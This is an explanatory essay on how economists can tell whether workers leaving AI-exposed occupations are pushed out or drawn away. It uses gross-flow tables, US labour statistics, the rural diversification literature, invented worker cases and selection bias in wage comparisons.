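# Pushed out or drawn away: how to tell why workers leave AI-exposed occupations

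## Job changes, AI exposure and the rural precedent

Some workers leave an occupation because they lose their job, or their pay and hours shrink, and they take what work they can find. Others give up a job they could have kept for a better one. Economists who study poor countries have long argued over which of these reasons explains why people leave farming. The same argument has now come up over AI-exposed occupations, where current artificial intelligence could do or speed up a large share of the tasks.

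If employment in an AI-exposed occupation in a city falls from 1,000 to 900 in a year, employers may have cut 100 positions. The people who held them may now drive delivery vans for less money. Or 100 people may have taken better-paid work in hospitals and construction firms, and their old employers may still be trying to replace them. The headcount is the same in both cases. Economists call the occupation a worker leaves the origin and the one the worker enters the destination. They describe a move as push when the origin got worse and as pull when the destination got better.

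### Net change and gross flows

The fall from 1,000 to 900 is a net change, the difference between the number of people who entered the occupation and the number who left. Those two numbers are the gross flows, and very different gross flows can produce the same net change. The invented figures below show three ways an occupation could lose a tenth of its workers in a year.

| | Better work elsewhere | Layoffs | Hiring freeze |
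|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Newcomers | +130 | +130 | +20 |
| Quit for another occupation | −170 | −60 | −60 |
| Laid off, then left the occupation | −20 | −130 | −20 |
| Retired | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Workers at the end | 900 | 900 | 900 |

In the middle column, 130 people are displaced workers, meaning they lost their jobs because employers cut the positions. In the right-hand column, hardly anyone in the occupation was harmed. The people who lost out are the roughly 110 whom employers would have hired in an ordinary year but did not, and no count of the occupation's workers includes them. Retirement accounts for much of the decline in this column. If 40 people retired each year, nobody else left and employers stopped hiring, the occupation would shrink by a tenth in two and a half years without any layoffs.

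Even the full table would not show whether workers were pushed out or drawn away. It puts a person who quits because the employer halved the available shifts in the same row as a person who quits for a raise. Moves within an occupation are a separate problem. If one firm lays off an accountant and another hires them as an accountant, layoffs and hires both rise but the occupation's headcount stays the same.

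Monthly hires and departures are far larger than the net change in jobs. American employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026, and 5.3 million left their jobs, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). Of those who left, 3.4 million quit and 1.6 million were laid off or dismissed. Most of the rest retired, died or transferred within the same company. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the net gain in payroll jobs that month at 3,000 on the latest estimate. The hiring and departure figures come from a different survey than the net figure, with a slightly different reference date, so they do not match exactly, but employers made roughly 1,800 hires for each job added.

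### How researchers score exposure

To test whether AI is causing any of this movement, researchers first need to rank occupations by how much AI could affect them. The best-known method comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They used a US government database that lists each occupation's tasks. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 classified each task by whether access to such a model would at least halve the time needed with no loss of quality. In the version that most later work uses, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone would be enough, 0.5 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. For example, if an occupation has twenty equally weighted tasks, and a chatbot alone would be enough for six and extra software would be needed for eight, its score is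 (6 + 4) ÷ 20, or 0.5.

A score of this kind measures what is technically possible. Newer scores also include data on what people do with AI. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built one called observed exposure by combining the theoretical ratings with records of how people use Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave more weight to work-related uses, and to uses where the AI does the task outright instead of assisting a person. The two kinds of score can differ widely. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while actual use reached 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. The 33% figure dates from early 2026 and covers only Claude, so it leaves out work done with rival tools.

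The choice of exposure score determines which workers count as exposed. According to a Brookings review of the research, several clerical and office occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current AI use. Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, such as how heavily employers over-hired during the pandemic or how easily people can do the work from home. An employment gap between high-scoring and low-scoring occupations could reflect any of these differences.

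A high exposure score does not necessarily mean job loss, partly because employment also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose an AI tool lets each of 1,000 workers produce 25% more. For the same exposure score, employers would need 880 workers if customers bought only 10% more of the product when its price fell, and 1,120 if they bought 40% more.

Exposure can also either raise or lower pay. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains that when a technology takes over the tasks that need the least expertise, the specialists who remain can become more valuable. When it makes expert skills available to people who lack them, more applicants qualify, so employment may grow and wages fall. The review concludes that it remains unclear whether exposure helps or harms workers, and it criticises the usual exposure scores for ignoring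 the costs, laws and habits that determine how fast employers adopt a tool. The scores also miss that an occupation with little exposure can be affected if it is close to a heavily exposed one, because workers leaving the exposed occupation will look for jobs there.

According to TechInformed's account of their paper, Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment so far among workers in the most AI-exposed occupations. This is only partly reassuring, because two of the three cases in the table above would barely change unemployment in the occupation.

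### What the American figures cover

Most of the evidence for the United States comes from three official sources. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, describes two of them. One is the household survey, which covers about 60,000 households. Interviewers find out who in each home is working, looking for work or doing neither, and the Bureau uses the answers to calculate the unemployment rate. The survey also records how people became unemployed. Of the 7.1 million unemployed in October 2026, 3.2 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one, while 766,000 had quit. The rest were entering or re-entering the labour force.

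The payroll survey draws on the records of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which account for roughly a quarter of payroll jobs outside farming. It is a much better guide to monthly changes in employment than the household survey, but it omits farm workers and self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated. If a company lays off a designer who then freelances, the payroll count falls by one, but the household survey still counts the designer as employed.

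The gross flows come from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which employers report openings, hires, quits and layoffs. *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) gives the results for the whole economy, by industry and by size of workplace. The bureau does not publish them by occupation, so an accountant who quits a hospital appears under health care. Researchers who want detail on particular occupations and age groups have therefore turned to private payroll records, especially those of ADP, which processes wages for other firms. The household survey records occupations, but Brookings notes that its sample is too small to split narrow age groups finely by AI exposure.

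### The labour market in late 2026

By these measures the United States ended 2026 with few people out of work and few people finding new jobs. Unemployment stood at 4.0% in November. Payrolls fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000, and the bureau called them "essentially unchanged" (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026). The bureau also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier estimates for September and October, and hourly pay had risen 3% in a year in which prices rose 3.7% (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

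November's fall in payrolls deserves little weight, because the bureau treats a monthly change in that survey as statistically significant only at about 122,000, some twenty times the size of the fall. The JOLTS evidence of stalled hiring is firmer because it has lasted. In October employers hired at a monthly rate of 3.4% of employment and laid off or dismissed about 1%, a layoff rate that *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) describes as near historic lows. The quit rate slipped to 2.1%. According to Marketplace's *Quits ticked up, but economists say it's still a terrible time* (2026), hiring in the autumn was at about the pace of 2012 and 2013, when unemployment was much higher.

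The labour economist Guy Berger (2026), in *JOLTS Recap (September)*, estimates that 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points of the weakness in the hiring rate is unrelated to the business cycle, so a stronger economy alone would not bring those hires back. AI could be one cause, along with an ageing workforce and other factors. Some of the October figures are evidence against this. Finance and insurance had 162,000 more openings than the month before, and professional and business services had 108,000 more. Irwin counts both among the fields that look most vulnerable to AI. However, openings do not always lead to hires, and the overall hiring rate did not change.

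Rainey quotes two economists who read the November report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it strong, arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers have run out of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it shockingly weak, because few industries were hiring. A flat payroll count fits either reading, just as a shrinking occupation could mean that workers were pushed out or drawn away. Deciding between the readings takes evidence the count leaves out, especially on pay. Pay that trails inflation counts against Weinberg's reading, since employers who are short of workers usually raise wages.

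### The rural question

Development economists faced this problem in the countryside of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Farming households there were earning more and more of their income in the rural non-farm sector, which includes all rural work outside farming, from street trading to factory jobs. Haggblade, Hazell and Reardon (2002) estimated in *Strategies for Stimulating Poverty-Alleviating Growth in the Rural Nonfarm Economy* that around 2000 the sector supplied roughly a quarter of full-time rural employment in developing countries and 35 to 40% of rural incomes. Economists agreed that the shift was large but disagreed about whether it was good news.

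On the optimistic account, the rural non-farm sector grew because farming prospered. Better seeds and tools let fewer people grow more food, which freed family members for other work. The extra income gave households savings to invest in a mill or a shop. New businesses had customers because modern farms needed pumps, fertiliser and transport, and families with money to spare bought clothes, schooling and trips to town.

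The pessimists saw non-farm work as a residual sector, which people enter because they can no longer live off the land and cannot find enough work elsewhere. Start (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the Rural Non-farm Economy*, sets out both positions. He separates strategies that people choose and that leave them with a surplus from survival strategies that run down what they own. He also describes how a sector can grow without progress. When farm incomes collapse in a fairly prosperous district, customers who used to buy goods from the city switch to cheaper and worse local products, and local non-farm business expands because the district has become poorer.

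Researchers resolved part of the disagreement by looking at which households did which work. Haggblade and colleagues describe poor households driven into basket making, weaving and petty trade, while their richer neighbours ran mechanical mills or worked in health care and transport. According to Start, the best non-farm work often paid more than the best farming, and the worst paid less than the worst farming. An average non-farm share of 40% could therefore describe a village of thriving traders, a village in distress, or a village with both kinds of household. Being pushed out of farming also did not always lead to a bad result. Start describes Epstein's 1973 study of two Indian villages, one with irrigation and one without. People in the dry village had to find other work or migrate, and many of the old ties of patronage broke down as they did so, while the irrigated village prospered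 and kept its hierarchy.

The parallel with AI has limits. Rural families often added a trade to their farming, or took one up for the dry season, without leaving the land, whereas an American office worker who changes occupation usually gives up one full-time job for another. Many rural families also had no unemployment insurance or savings to support them while they looked for work, which made bad jobs harder to refuse. In both settings, however, observers can see that people moved but have to infer why from indirect evidence.

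The rural economists relied mainly on wages, surveys and the order of events. They compared earnings at the origin and the destination, and a large wage premium (the gap between the two) made desperation a less likely motive. In household surveys, they asked people why they had taken up the new work, or inferred the reason from what the family owned and how its harvests had gone. They also looked at dates. Growth in non-farm work in the months after a drought suggested push, while growth after a factory opened nearby, with farm incomes steady, suggested pull. For an AI-exposed occupation, researchers could compare the dates when employers began to use AI tools, cut back hiring or reduced pay with the dates when pay and vacancies improved in the occupations its workers moved to.

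## What push, pull, distress and opportunity mean

Researchers can use wages, surveys and dates to determine why people moved only if the words for the reasons have exact meanings. People use "pushed out" to describe a layoff, a pay cut, a bad outcome or just an unwelcome change at work, so studies that count different ones can seem to contradict each other.

### When a worker moves

Economists usually treat a change of job as a comparison. Let O be what the origin job is worth to the worker over a year, D what the destination job is worth, and C the cost of getting from one to the other. The worker moves when

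**D − C > O**

O and D cover pay, hours, security, prospects and how much the worker likes the work, all converted into money. C includes retraining, weeks without income and any seniority that does not transfer, spread over the years the worker expects to stay in the new job.

Suppose a bookkeeper's job is worth $50,000 a year to her, a job in a hospital admissions office is worth $48,000, and switching would cost the equivalent of $3,000 a year. The hospital job is worth $45,000 after that cost, so she stays. If her employer then cuts her hours and the value of her job falls to $42,000, the hospital job is $3,000 better and she switches. But she would also switch, for the same $3,000 gain, if the bookkeeping job stayed at $50,000 and the hospital raised its offer by $8,000, to $56,000.

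If the differences are all in pay, an observer would record in both cases that a bookkeeper left for a job that paid $6,000 more than bookkeeping did on the day she left. But after the cost of moving, she ends up $5,000 a year below where she started if her hours were cut, and $3,000 above it if the hospital raised its pay.

Some moves are not caused by a change in either job. A person might already prefer the hospital but go there only when a free training course lowers C. Another might leave because a spouse has found work in a different city.

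### Two questions about what would have happened

The inequality suggests defining push and pull by what the worker would have done if one of the two jobs had not changed. A worker was pushed if they would have stayed had the old job kept its terms, but would have left even if the new job had not improved. A worker was pulled if they would have left even if the old job had kept its terms, but would have stayed had the new job not improved.

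The bookkeeper moves only if the combined change exceeds $5,000, regardless of how much comes from each side. The table shows four ways this can happen.

| Fall at the origin | Rise at the destination | Would have left if the old job had kept its terms? | Would have left if the new job had not improved? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | None | No | Yes | Push |
| None | $8,000 | Yes | No | Pull |
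| $3,000 | $3,000 | No | No | Both changes together |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | Yes | Yes | Either change alone |

When each side changes by $3,000, both answers are no. Neither change was enough by itself to make the bookkeeper leave, and she could honestly name either as her reason. Protecting her hours would have kept her in the job. When each side changes by $6,000, both answers are yes. Protecting her hours would not have kept her, because the hospital's offer was enough by itself.

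Both answers are also yes for people who would have left even if nothing had changed, such as someone following a spouse. Occupations lose people like this every year. Counting them as pushed or pulled overstates that cause, so researchers usually compare an occupation's departures with those in an ordinary year or in a similar occupation.

Labeling a move as push or pull requires estimating what would have happened if the old job had kept its terms, because nobody can observe that. Workers can guess, and researchers can compare them with similar people whose jobs did not change.

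### Cause and outcome

Push and pull describe why a worker moves. A distress-driven move is a push that also leaves the worker worse off than before the original job deteriorated. An opportunity-driven move happens because another job became better than the original one, which was still available on the same terms. It is defined only by its cause, so it can still turn out badly.

| | Better off than before | Worse off than before |
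|---|---|---|
| **Pushed** | Forced out, then found something better | Distress-driven move |
| **Pulled** | Opportunity-driven move that paid off | Opportunity-driven move that went wrong |

Workers can be pushed into a better job or pulled into a worse one because they do not know about every job or how it will turn out. If they did, anyone who would have stayed in the old job on its old terms would value it above the new one, and so would lose by moving. In practice, people who are content with their jobs rarely look for others, and a layoff can lead them to one they would have taken years ago. Workers drawn away by a better offer can end up worse off if the new employer breaks its promises or goes bankrupt. So a finding that people who left an occupation now earn more on average does not show that better jobs drew them away.

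The table compares the new job with the worker's position before anything changed. Comparing it with the old job on its worsened terms gives a different answer. After the cut in hours, moving is worth $3,000 a year more to the bookkeeper than staying, although she is $5,000 below where she began. People with accurate information move only if it leaves them better off than staying, so on this second measure no well-informed mover would count as distressed, by definition.

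Being pushed is also different from leaving involuntarily. Employment records sort departures by who ended the job, so a layoff is involuntary and a quit is voluntary, whereas push and pull depend on which job changed. A layoff is an extreme case of push because the origin job disappears, but a worker who resigns after a pay cut has also been pushed, because the origin job got worse. A worker can even be laid off and pulled. For example, when a company asks for volunteers for redundancy, an employee who has already accepted a better job elsewhere may volunteer to collect the payment. The company counts her among its job cuts, although she was already leaving for the better job.

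### Four cases

The four workers below are invented. Each has left an AI-exposed occupation.

A freelance translator earned $60,000 a year until agencies, which now use AI for first drafts, halved their rates. She takes a teaching job at $40,000. This is a push, because the school's pay had not changed and she would have kept translating if the rates had held. It is also a distress-driven move, because she earns less than she did before the rates fell. A survey that asked only about her current options would record a raise, since she could now earn only $30,000 translating. If the school paid $65,000, the move would still be a push, even though she would earn more than she ever had. Whether she was better off would depend on why she had not gone into teaching earlier. If she had never looked into it, she probably gained. If she had known about the salary and preferred the freedom of translating,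 the extra $5,000 may not make up for losing that freedom.

A paralegal leaves a secure job at a law firm for a higher salary at a start-up, which folds fourteen months later. The law firm had not changed her job, so the move is a pull, and it remains one after the start-up fails. A survey would find her better off twelve months after the move and probably worse off at eighteen months. Losing the start-up job is a separate push from a different employer. If the law firm has meanwhile replaced most of its paralegals with software, she might have lost that job too, but this does not change why she left.

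An accountant retires at 60 because he does not want to learn his firm's new AI tools. His salary and hours had not changed, his pension had not become more generous, and nobody asked him to go. He would have stayed until 65 if the firm had kept its old software, so he was pushed, although the firm's records will show a retirement and many people would say he chose to stop. The move also meets the definition of distress, because he would have preferred the old job on its old terms. The word may sound strong for someone with a comfortable pension, but the definition covers any loss, and the size of the loss has to be measured separately. A colleague who retires at 60 because her savings have grown faster than expected is pulled, and the firm's records will look the same. If the accountant had retired out of fear before the tools arrived, the cause would be harder to date.

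A designer on $72,000 a year loses her job when her employer cuts the design team. She gets three months' pay as severance, spends five months looking, and finds a job at $79,200. This is a push, and she is a displaced worker, even though she eventually ends up ahead. Leaving aside tax and unemployment benefit, she lost $30,000 in wages while out of work and received $18,000 in severance, so she started the new job $12,000 behind. The raise is worth $600 a month, so she needs 20 months to make up the difference. Severance may have helped her get the higher salary, because it let her turn down the first offers.

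Relying on pay, employment records or the worker's own account alone would misclassify at least one of these cases. The translator's pay can rise even though distress drove the move, the accountant's departure looks like an ordinary retirement in employment records, and the designer might say two years later that the layoff was the best thing that ever happened to her.

### What rural economists meant by the words

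The vocabulary comes largely from research on why farming households in poor countries take on other work, which rural economists call diversification. Ellis (2000), in *The determinants of rural livelihood diversification in developing countries*, distinguished diversification of necessity from diversification by choice. Ellis used this distinction to examine six influences: the seasons, risk, labour markets, credit markets, plans for building up assets, and ways of coping after something goes wrong. Ellis concluded that in precarious conditions several sources of income make a family more secure, and that this benefit outweighs diversification's bad reputation as a sign of desperation.

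Barrett and Reardon (2000), in *Asset, Activity, and Income Diversification Among African Agriculturalists*, contrasted desperation with opportunity and listed the forces behind each. The pull forces were rising incomes, better access to markets, and the growth of roads and towns. The push forces were shortages of resources such as land, and the need to reduce risk from weather, disease and unstable prices. The terms caused enough trouble that Barrett, Reardon and Webb (2001) spent much of *Nonfarm income diversification and household livelihood strategies in rural Africa*, their introduction to a special journal issue, on the field's conceptual problems.

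*The Nonfarm Sector and Rural Development* (Islam, 1997) counts workers as pushed if they took up non-farm work because agriculture was stagnant. In the dry zones of western India, for example, Islam found that many workers moved away or commuted to towns because there was little else to do nearby. Islam also noted that when governments privatised large public companies, the laid-off staff might start small rural businesses or work in them for lower pay. An occupation's growth is therefore weak evidence that better jobs drew its new workers there.

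Other definitions combine cause and outcome. Start uses "pull" for chosen strategies that leave a surplus and "push" for survival strategies. Davis and Bezemer (2003), in *Key emerging and conceptual issues in the development of the RNFE*, distinguish distress-push from demand-pull. In distress-push, adversity sets a household on a downward path, and its members take up work that is less productive than farming would be if farming could employ them fully. In demand-pull, the household responds to a new market or technology that can raise its income. These definitions cannot classify a designer who is forced out and does well, or a paralegal who is lured away and does badly. They suit villages where cause and outcome usually match, but using them to study AI would mean assuming a match that researchers need to test.

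The rural literature also disagrees about whether risk is a push or a pull. Barrett and Reardon list the wish to escape risky farming as a push. Davis and Bezemer cite an earlier study, by Reardon and colleagues, in which workers are pulled when non-farm work pays better than farming and is less risky. That criterion also doesn't separate cases where non-farm work improved from cases where farm incomes collapsed, just as the bookkeeper's $6,000 gap could come from either job. The counterfactual questions treat risk more consistently. A family that left because farming became riskier was pushed, while one whose farming was always risky was pulled if it left for a new, safer job.

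Entrepreneurship researchers similarly distinguish people who start a business out of necessity, because they lack other work, from people who start one because they see an opportunity. Nagler and Naudé (2017), in *Non-farm entrepreneurship in rural sub-Saharan Africa*, equate push with necessity and pull with opportunity. Using household surveys from six countries, they found that almost 42% of rural households ran a business outside farming. More than 80% of these businesses employed nobody from outside the household, and many were in petty trade and other work that is easy to enter. The distinction also applies to AI-exposed occupations, where many people who leave a salaried job become freelancers. A count of self-employed designers, for example, will include both those who lost their jobs and those who had more clients than their employer could serve.

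### People who cannot move

Worsening conditions at the origin do not always make people leave. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Rural Non-Farm Income in Developing Countries* (1998) distinguishes a household's incentive to take up non-farm work from its capacity to do so. A poor farmer may have a strong incentive to buy a truck and go into transport but no savings and no way to borrow. Richer neighbours need the extra income less but can pay for the truck themselves, so they may be the ones who diversify.

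Recent evidence fits this. Mutsami, Parlasca and Qaim (2024), in *The evolving role of farm and off-farm jobs in rural Africa*, surveyed 2,685 households in selected regions of Kenya, Namibia, Tanzania and Zambia. Work and transfers from outside the family farm supplied 60% of household income on average, and the share was higher in richer households. Good off-farm jobs also make households richer, which must explain part of this pattern. Still, Alobo Loison (2015), in *Rural Livelihood Diversification in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review of earlier research, also reports that mostly better-off smallholders diversify successfully.

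The worker must often pay C before D brings in anything. A translator with savings can take a year off to qualify as a teacher, while one without savings may keep translating at half the old rate. The second translator has lost as much income as the first, but she will not appear in any study of leavers. Such studies can therefore miss much of the harm, and an occupation with a steady headcount may contain many people who would leave if they could afford to.

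### Push without hardship

Push has a milder meaning in research on structural change, the long shift of workers from farming into industry and services. In *Structural Change out of Agriculture*, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2009) use "labor push" to mean that better farm technology frees workers to leave farming. Each farmer grows more food, but people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer (Engel's law), so fewer farmers can feed everyone and the rest can do other work. "Labor pull" means that better industrial technology raises factory pay and attracts workers.

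Neither push nor pull hurts anyone in the model, because workers change sector at no cost and pay is always equal in the two sectors. Both raise rural and urban wages, but they affect prices differently. Better farming makes manufactured goods more expensive relative to food, and better factories make them cheaper. Measured in food, as pay is in the model, an advance in farming raises farm wages, but demand for manufactured goods raises factory wages by more until enough workers have switched. A farm worker who switches is therefore following a better offer and counts as pulled under the counterfactual definitions, although the model's term for the process is push.

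The same confusion could easily arise over AI. If a tool doubles what each accountant can do and clients buy only a little more accounting, the economy needs fewer accountants, and a growth economist might say that AI is pushing labour out of accountancy. Accountants could still earn more than before, and some might leave for even better jobs. An individual worker is pushed out only if pay, hours, security or prospects in accountancy got worse.

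The direction of the shift also depends on who buys the product. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke point out that in a small country that trades freely at world prices, better farming draws workers into agriculture, because farmers can sell the extra food abroad. By the same logic, a country that sells accounting services to the rest of the world could end up with more accountants after adopting AI.

### What changes in a rich country

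Distress in rural villages usually takes the form of poor work, because families without insurance or credit cannot wait for something better. Nagler and Naudé note that when a household member loses a job, the family business often takes that person on. Start describes the residual sector as a safety net in harsh years, but says its jobs are often exploitative. Hardly anyone in these villages is officially unemployed, even in a bad year, so distress shows up in what people earn and how many hours they have to work for it.

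In a country with unemployment insurance, severance pay and pensions, a worker who loses a job also has the option of waiting. The value of waiting, B, comes from benefits and savings. The worker will take a poor job only if D − C is greater than both B and whatever remains of O. As B rises, people turn down the worst jobs, and distress shows up in unemployment or early retirement instead of in wages. A study of an AI-exposed occupation that looked only at the pay of leavers who had found new jobs would miss these people, and it might report good results because those with the worst prospects had not yet accepted a job.

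American unemployment insurance generally covers laid-off employees but excludes most freelancers and most people who quit. The salaried designer can wait for five months, but the translator whose rates halve is more like the farmer after a failed harvest. Distress in her occupation will probably appear as low-paid work and second jobs. Researchers studying the United States therefore need the rural indicators for some occupations and the unemployment figures for others.

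A farm family can often return to its land when a drought ends, but a laid-off accountant's position no longer exists, and employers are unlikely to give up a tool that saves them money. Rural researchers also often study households rather than individuals. Barrett and Reardon warn that a family can appear to have diversified although each member does only one kind of work, with the men earning wages elsewhere and the women farming. Labour statistics in rich countries mostly assign each person to one main occupation, so an accountant who starts driving for a delivery company at weekends because her hours have been cut will still count as an accountant.

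### Mixed motives

People rarely move for one reason, which is an obvious objection to these distinctions. The bookkeeper's hours may be cut in the same year that the hospital raises its pay, and she may also dislike her manager and live nearer the hospital. The rural evidence supports this. *Patterns and determinants of household income diversification in rural Senegal and Kenya*, an analysis of 1,747 farm households, found push and pull factors operating at the same time, both within and between regions. Davis and Bezemer place households on a spectrum between distress and demand and warn against typologies that include only the rich and the poor.

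The objection is a good reason not to label individuals, but it weakens claims about groups less. Suppose 100 people leave an occupation in a year when its pay falls and pay elsewhere rises, and none of them would have left without these changes. The pay cut would have been enough by itself to make 60 of them leave, and the higher pay elsewhere would have been enough by itself for 30, with 10 people counted in both groups. At least one of the changes would therefore have been enough by itself for 80 people, and the other 20 left only because both happened.

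Without the pay cut, 30 people would have left, so the pay cut accounts for 70 departures. Without the better jobs, 60 would have left, so the better jobs account for 40. These numbers add up to 110 because the 20 people who needed both changes are counted twice, while the 10 who would have left for either reason alone are not counted at all. One economist could report that push explains 70% of the departures and another that pull explains 40%, and both would be right. Each percentage is the share of leavers who would have stayed if that change had not happened.

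Studies of rural households have estimated effects of this sort. Musumba, Palm and colleagues used data from 2009 and 2011 on 1,773 households in eight African countries to study why families take up more than one kind of work. Nagler and Naudé found that in Uganda, households that had recently gone short of food were more likely to run a business, while in Malawi and Niger they were less likely to. Hunger may push some families into business and leave others without the money to start one. The reverse could also be true, since a failing business can leave a family short of food.

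Estimates of push or pull are more convincing when only one of them changes. For example, a drought might ruin the harvest in one district while wages in the nearest town stay the same. Similarly, agencies might cut rates for Spanish translators a year before they cut them for Finnish translators, while schools continue to offer both groups the same pay. If Spanish translators left for teaching in larger numbers than Finnish translators that year, the difference would be a fair estimate of the push, provided that nothing else had changed only for Spanish translators.

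## Whether people who leave end up better paid

Rural economists took a large wage premium as a sign that desperation had not driven people out of farming. The same test for an AI-exposed occupation would compare what former bookkeepers earn now with what bookkeeping pays. But the premium grows whether pay falls in the old job or rises in the new one, so a large premium doesn't rule out that workers were pushed out.

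### How a pay cut can look like a raise

In this example, a worker's job pays 100 a year. Another job pays 90, and switching would cost the equivalent of 5 a year, so the worker stays. The table shows what happens if the other job's pay rises to 115, and what happens if the current job's pay falls to 70 instead.

| | At the start | Other job improves | Old job worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old job pays | 100 | 100 | 70 |
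| Other job pays | 90 | 115 | 90 |
| Other job, less the cost of moving | 85 | 110 | 85 |
| Wage premium | −10% | +15% | +29% |
| What the worker does | Stays | Moves | Moves |
| Worker's gain or loss against the original 100 | 0 | +10 | −15 |

The premium is almost twice as large for the second worker, who took a pay cut, so anyone who read a bigger premium as a sign of better opportunities would get the two cases backwards. Comparing the new pay with what the old job paid before either job changed avoids this mistake. On that comparison, the first worker's pay rose by 15% and the second's fell by 10%.

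It is hard to choose which earlier wage to compare with the new one, because pay seldom falls all at once. Suppose the old job paid 100, then 90, 80 and 70 in successive years, and the worker left in the last year for a job paying 90. A survey that asked about the previous year's job would compare 90 with 80 and record a raise of 12.5%. Comparing 90 with the original 100 shows a 10% cut, but even that may understate the loss. If similar workers elsewhere had raises of 3% in each of those three years, the old job would have paid about 109 had it kept pace, and the new job pays about 18% less than that.

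Even the corrected comparison measures only how the move turned out, and not why the worker left.

### Following the same person

Most pay data cover different people in each occupation, such as farmers and shop workers, rather than following individuals as they change jobs. If the people who left farming had more schooling or drive than those who stayed, which economists call selection, they would have earned more than the stayers anywhere.

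Suppose one villager could earn 100 in farming or 110 in town, and another could earn 50 or 55. If the first works in town and the second farms, pay in town is 120% higher than pay on the farm, although each would earn only 10% more in town than in farming. The other 110 percentage points come from comparing two people with different abilities.

Researchers who have several years of data on the same people can remove much of this with a regression:

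**log(pay of person i in year t) = aᵢ + b × Nᵢₜ + c × Xᵢₜ + error**

N is 1 in years when the person works outside farming and 0 otherwise, and X stands for things that change over time, such as age. The term aᵢ is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each person that absorbs whatever stays the same about them, including talent, family background and (for most adults) schooling. The coefficient b is then the average change in log pay when the same person switches sector, estimated only from people who switch. Economists quote such differences in log points, or hundredths of a natural logarithm. Small ones are close to percentages, so 9 log points is a gain of about 9%, but 36 log points is a gain of 43%.

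Fixed effects remove only what stays constant over time, so they don't correct for a bad year just before the move, which is the problem in the table. If the researcher has data only for the year at 70 and the year at 90, b is about 25 log points, a large gain. With two earlier years at 100 as well, b compares the year at 90 with an average of the good and bad years and falls to about 1 log point. The move then looks as if it made no difference, although the worker still earns 10% less than at the start.

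### How much of the farm gap survives

Development economists have been arguing about selection for more than a decade, with far more data than anyone has on AI. They start from the agricultural productivity gap, which is output per worker outside farming divided by output per worker in farming. If half a country's workers farm and they produce a fifth of its output, the gap is (0.8 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (0.2 ÷ 0.5), or 4. Douglas Gollin, David Lagakos and Michael Waugh showed in 2014 that a large gap remained in poor countries after adjusting for differences in hours and schooling. This suggested that millions of farmers could have been much more productive outside farming.

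The gap has also lasted. Gollin, Lagakos and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Agricultural Productivity Gaps*, combined census and national accounts data for 68 countries and found no meaningful decline in the average country since the 1980s, although nearly all of them had moved workers out of farming. Turkey's gap went from 6.5 to 7. Tanzania's fell from almost 12 to about 5, while China's and India's widened. In their model, departures narrow the gap by making the remaining farmers scarcer, but productivity outside farming grew faster in many countries and widened it again. They conclude that the gaps are real and that barriers to moving help to keep them open. Because such a premium can persist through decades of people leaving, its size in any one year is weak evidence of why that year's leavers went.

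Output per worker is also a poor measure of pay, since part of it goes to the owners of land and machinery. The sceptics Gollin and colleagues cite point out that wage gaps are smaller than output gaps, and that people who switch sectors gain only modestly.

The best-known evidence for the second point comes from Hamory, Kleemans and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating Agricultural Productivity Gaps with Longitudinal Microdata*. They used surveys that followed individuals in Indonesia and Kenya for many years. Adding a fixed effect for each person cut the estimated productivity gaps by 67% to 92%. They also checked whether gains took time to appear, as they would if newcomers had to learn a trade, and found no gap up to five years after a move.

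Lagakos, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *Migration Costs and Observational Returns to Migration in the Developing World*, replied to an earlier version of that work. They applied the same method to moves from villages to cities in six countries (China, Ghana, Indonesia, Malawi, South Africa and Tanzania), using surveys of 183,169 people. Their result for Indonesia was similar to the earlier one, but returns in the other five countries were higher on average, and the overall return was 23%. In all six countries, the within-person gain was still well below the raw gap between city and village.

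Some of the disagreement is about measurement. Lagakos and colleagues used household consumption, while the earlier study used earnings. Some of the earnings data relied on people recalling past income, and recall errors make a real gain look smaller. Income data can also overstate gains. If self-employed farmers under-report their income and wage earners do not, a farmer who takes a wage job will seem to have had a raise. Consumption data avoid both problems and make it easier to adjust for higher city prices.

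I think selection explains most of the raw pay gap in the countries where researchers have followed people over time, and that the remaining gain varies a good deal between them.

### Why movers' gains can mislead

The main contribution of Lagakos and colleagues is the argument that the gains of people who move can differ greatly from what others would gain by moving. Suppose one villager would gain 10 by going to the city, at a cost of 5. Another would gain 40, but at a cost of 50, perhaps because she knows nobody there and would lose her neighbours' help in bad years. Only the first goes, and a survey that follows movers finds a gain of 10. If a subsidy then takes 15 off the cost, the second villager goes too and gains 40. The first survey was accurate about the villager who moved, but its figure of 10 was far below what the second stood to gain.

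An experiment in Bangladesh, in which researchers randomly offered travel subsidies to some rural people, provided a check on this. Among those without a subsidy, the return to migrating was 9 log points when estimated by the usual within-person method. Among people who migrated because of the subsidy, it was 36 log points, or about 43%. Returns across the six countries fit the same account, averaging 12 log points higher in regions that few people left than in regions that many left.

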